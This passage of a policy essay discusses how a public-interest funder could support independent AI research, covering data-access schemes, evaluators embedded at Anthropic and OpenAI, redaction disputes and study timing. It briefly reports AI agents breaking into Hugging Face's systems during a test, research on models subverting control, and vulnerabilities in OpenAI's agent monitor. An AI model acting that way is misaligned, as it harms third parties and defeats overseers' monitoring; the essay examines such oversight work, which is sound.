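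The scheme opened on 29 October 2025 and started slowly. *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (European Commission, 2026) reports 49 applications by 19 May 2026. Most sought social media data, and some concerned AI features on the platforms. In *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026), a Commission official acknowledged that no researcher had obtained any data nearly seven months after the scheme opened. A new system takes time to set up, but a delay that long could outlast the version of a chatbot that researchers wanted to study.

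*Research opportunities and challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* describes another obstacle for small research groups, which need access to data to win a grant but need money to pursue that access. A funder could help with small grants that pay for the data access application. The paper also warns that undisclosed changes to Meta's algorithms may have biased research on the 2020 American election. A similar right of access for AI research would have to require companies to tell researchers when they changed a model during a study.

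Article 40 applies to very large platforms and search engines, not to AI developers as such, so extending it to them would probably require new legislation. Chatbot usage data also raise harder privacy problems than most social media posts, because people tell chatbots things they would never publish, and removing names does little to disguise a long conversation about a divorce. Researchers could often work with totals, or run their analysis on the company's computers without copying the conversations.

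Governments also provide researchers with computing power. The US National Science Foundation began piloting a National AI Research Resource in 2024, and Britain has built supercomputers that academics can use, such as Isambard-AI in Bristol. But like AISI's computing credits, these resources do not let researchers look inside a company's private models.

### Evaluators inside the companies

During a cybersecurity test in summer 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to let independent evaluators work inside his company with much the same access as its staff. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same.

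Anthropic has come closer to keeping the promise. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly dispute.

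SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, examines a narrower subject than some other evaluators and needs Anthropic's approval before it publishes. Anthropic also named the consultancy Accenture as an embedded evaluator. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators need independence, including financial independence from the company they examine. But Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, and the two already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that nobody should be both a company's evaluator and its business partner.

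METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free, as METR's *Featured Research* discloses. This work would be hard to do without the companies' cooperation, so refusing their money does not make METR fully independent of them.

OpenAI announced its own arrangements on 16 November. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months at OpenAI studying whether its models try to subvert attempts to control them. Transluce's first assessment lasts six weeks.

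This falls well short of what Altman promised. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, objecting that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal messages. Only two of the four groups appeared to have permission to talk to employees. If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for such work, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

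Employees may also be afraid to talk. In October OpenAI fired three people who worked on safety, and two of them believe they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI said they had violated its rules on sensitive information, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Whoever is right, a funder could not solve this problem with grants, because staff would need legal protection when they answer an approved evaluator's questions.

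Even full access has limits when so few people use it. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic compared its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place in large banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objects that bank examiners work in whole teams and follow procedures established over decades. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he predicts that six people will spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. Bank examiners also have a regulator's authority, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI invited their evaluators and can presumably withdraw the invitation.

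### Who picks the questions

A company that sets the terms of access can also influence what evaluators study. METR proposed a broad survey of misaligned behaviour at OpenAI and asked to analyse internal incidents. OpenAI agreed to an assessment of its largest training run so far, and acknowledged in a footnote that this was narrower than METR's proposal. METR can set its own priorities within that run. The blogger thezvi points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of the four projects will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

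OpenAI may have good reasons to start small, since a broad investigation takes up staff time and exposes more secrets. But a study of whether a company keeps its safety promises could easily hurt the company, much as a head-to-head drug trial can hurt a drug's maker. A public-interest funder should commission this kind of study. It could ask the company whether a study was feasible and what it would expose, but leave the decision to a board on which the company had no vote.

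Koivula and Tlaie would have an independent nonprofit run their fund, with advice from industry and civil society. They would also move assessors to another company after a set period to keep them from growing too close to the one they examine. This arrangement resembles the Health Effects Institute's firewall and leaves a similar gap, because they do not specify who would choose what to assess.

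### What researchers may publish

On 5 November METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, done under an earlier arrangement separate from the embedded team. After studying internal data and interviewing staff over about 11 weeks, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. METR also thought the company's public risk report understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Outsiders could hardly have discovered this without access to the company's data and staff.

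They can't easily check it, either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to verify. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and would give others "a roadmap" for going faster.

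McCandlish may be right about the roadmap. If rapid progress is dangerous, a report that taught every competitor how to speed up would do harm. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead, and readers can't tell how much each motive contributed. Because Anthropic benefits from the secrecy, it should not have the final say on what is too dangerous to publish.

Some secrets deserve protection. In October METR and Redwood Research reported new vulnerabilities in the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents. Publishing exact instructions for evading the monitor before OpenAI had fixed it would have been reckless. That reason for secrecy ends once the fix is finished, but instructions for making a biological weapon should stay secret indefinitely. Commercial secrets are less important than either, and a funder could agree to withhold them for a year or two unless a study's conclusions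 depended on them.

Evaluators have already won some useful rights. METR can disclose that a company has redacted material and whether the redactions hid evidence that mattered to METR's findings. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI bars OpenAI from redacting a finding only because it is unfavourable. But Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

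These rights alert readers to a gap but don't fill it. A small panel of people with security clearance and no financial stake in the industry would be better. The company would have to justify each redaction to the panel, which would have 30 days to decide. Government officials could run it, but a body such as AISI would be a poor choice because it relies on companies' goodwill for access to their models. Companies would probably object to showing their secrets to even more people, so the panel should see only the disputed passages.

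A funder could also follow the example of the Six Cities reanalysis and pay a second group of evaluators to confidentially examine the evidence that Anthropic redacted. The evaluators would then report whether that evidence supports METR's conclusions.

Heavy redaction can be avoided. In early 2026 METR assessed the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

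Researchers must also protect what companies show them. METR (2026) says it restricts logins to approved devices and controls which programs its computers can run. Even so, attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in 2026 and later probed its systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. A university department would struggle to match these precautions, so a funder would have to pay for security or provide a secure place to work.

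### Questions that outlast a model

PCORI's studies take five years on average from start to dissemination. METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risks of Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026 and had evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 by September. If companies replaced their main models every six months, the results of a five-year study would come out ten models after it began.

Some answers would still be useful by then. People's responses to losing an AI companion they are attached to probably change more slowly than the software does, as do AI's effects on how children learn and how adults find work. Studying the effects on learning and work also requires measurements from before the technology spread. Research on general methods, such as debate between AI systems, may even become more valuable as models improve. A long study can also track whether a company keeps its promises from one model to the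 next.

Other research has to be done quickly, because tests of an unreleased model are most useful before the release, and evidence about an incident may disappear if nobody collects it. METR published its investigation of the Hugging Face attack on 26 August, about six weeks after the attack. One of its staff spent just three weeks testing Anthropic's internal monitoring. No team could have done either if it had first had to write a grant application and wait for a panel to score it.

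This kind of work needs standing teams, which already have salaries, security arrangements and agreements with companies. Rapid grants suit problems that come up outside those teams' expertise, such as a sudden change to a chatbot that many teenagers use. With the $47m from the levy, for example, a funder might spend:

- $20m on four standing teams, at METR's estimate of $5m each
- $17m on studies lasting three years or more
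- $10m on grants that it promises to decide within a month

Researchers can also update parts of a long study as it runs. In a five-year study of AI companions, they could continue the interviews with teenagers unchanged while sending the same test conversations to each new model. Repeating the tests would show whether an early finding still applied, and would cost far less than starting another study.

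Quick studies leave less time to find mistakes. A standing team may also become used to the company it works with every day. Koivula and Tlaie's rotation rule would reduce that risk, but a new team would take time to learn the company's systems. A funder could replace a few members at a time instead of the whole team.

### Somebody who can act on the answer

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the company's August report. METR agrees that Anthropic's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR could publish that judgment, but it had no power to make Anthropic act on it.

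In June 2026 Amodei called for a government agency that could block a model or withdraw it from the market, much as American regulators can ground an unsafe aircraft. The Decoder reports that his proposal would require outside tests for risks from cyber-attacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. Large companies can afford such tests more easily than small ones, so the proposal could also protect Anthropic from new competitors. That is a reason to exempt models with modest abilities, but not the most powerful ones.

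Legislation may take years. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. The accord that American companies signed at the White House in September 2026 is voluntary, and President Trump has praised the companies for policing themselves.

Koivula and Tlaie suggest that insurers could act sooner by charging less to companies that pass credible outside assessments. This would be difficult for the worst risks, because a single failure could harm people worldwide at once. They therefore also want laws that make developers liable for harm, which would give companies a reason to pay attention to bad results.

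The funder should probably not have the power to block products. Italy's medicines agency managed to be both funder and regulator in the case of low-dose rituximab, but the commercial stakes were small. If an AI funder could take a profitable model off the market, companies would contest every research question it proposed and share as little as possible. A separate regulator could use the findings and require companies to give researchers access.

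The funder and the regulator would still need to talk before a study began, to avoid a legal delay like the one that followed the IVAN eye-drug trial. For example, before the trial of a month's break from AI companions, the funder could ask the regulator how large an effect on loneliness would justify an age limit.
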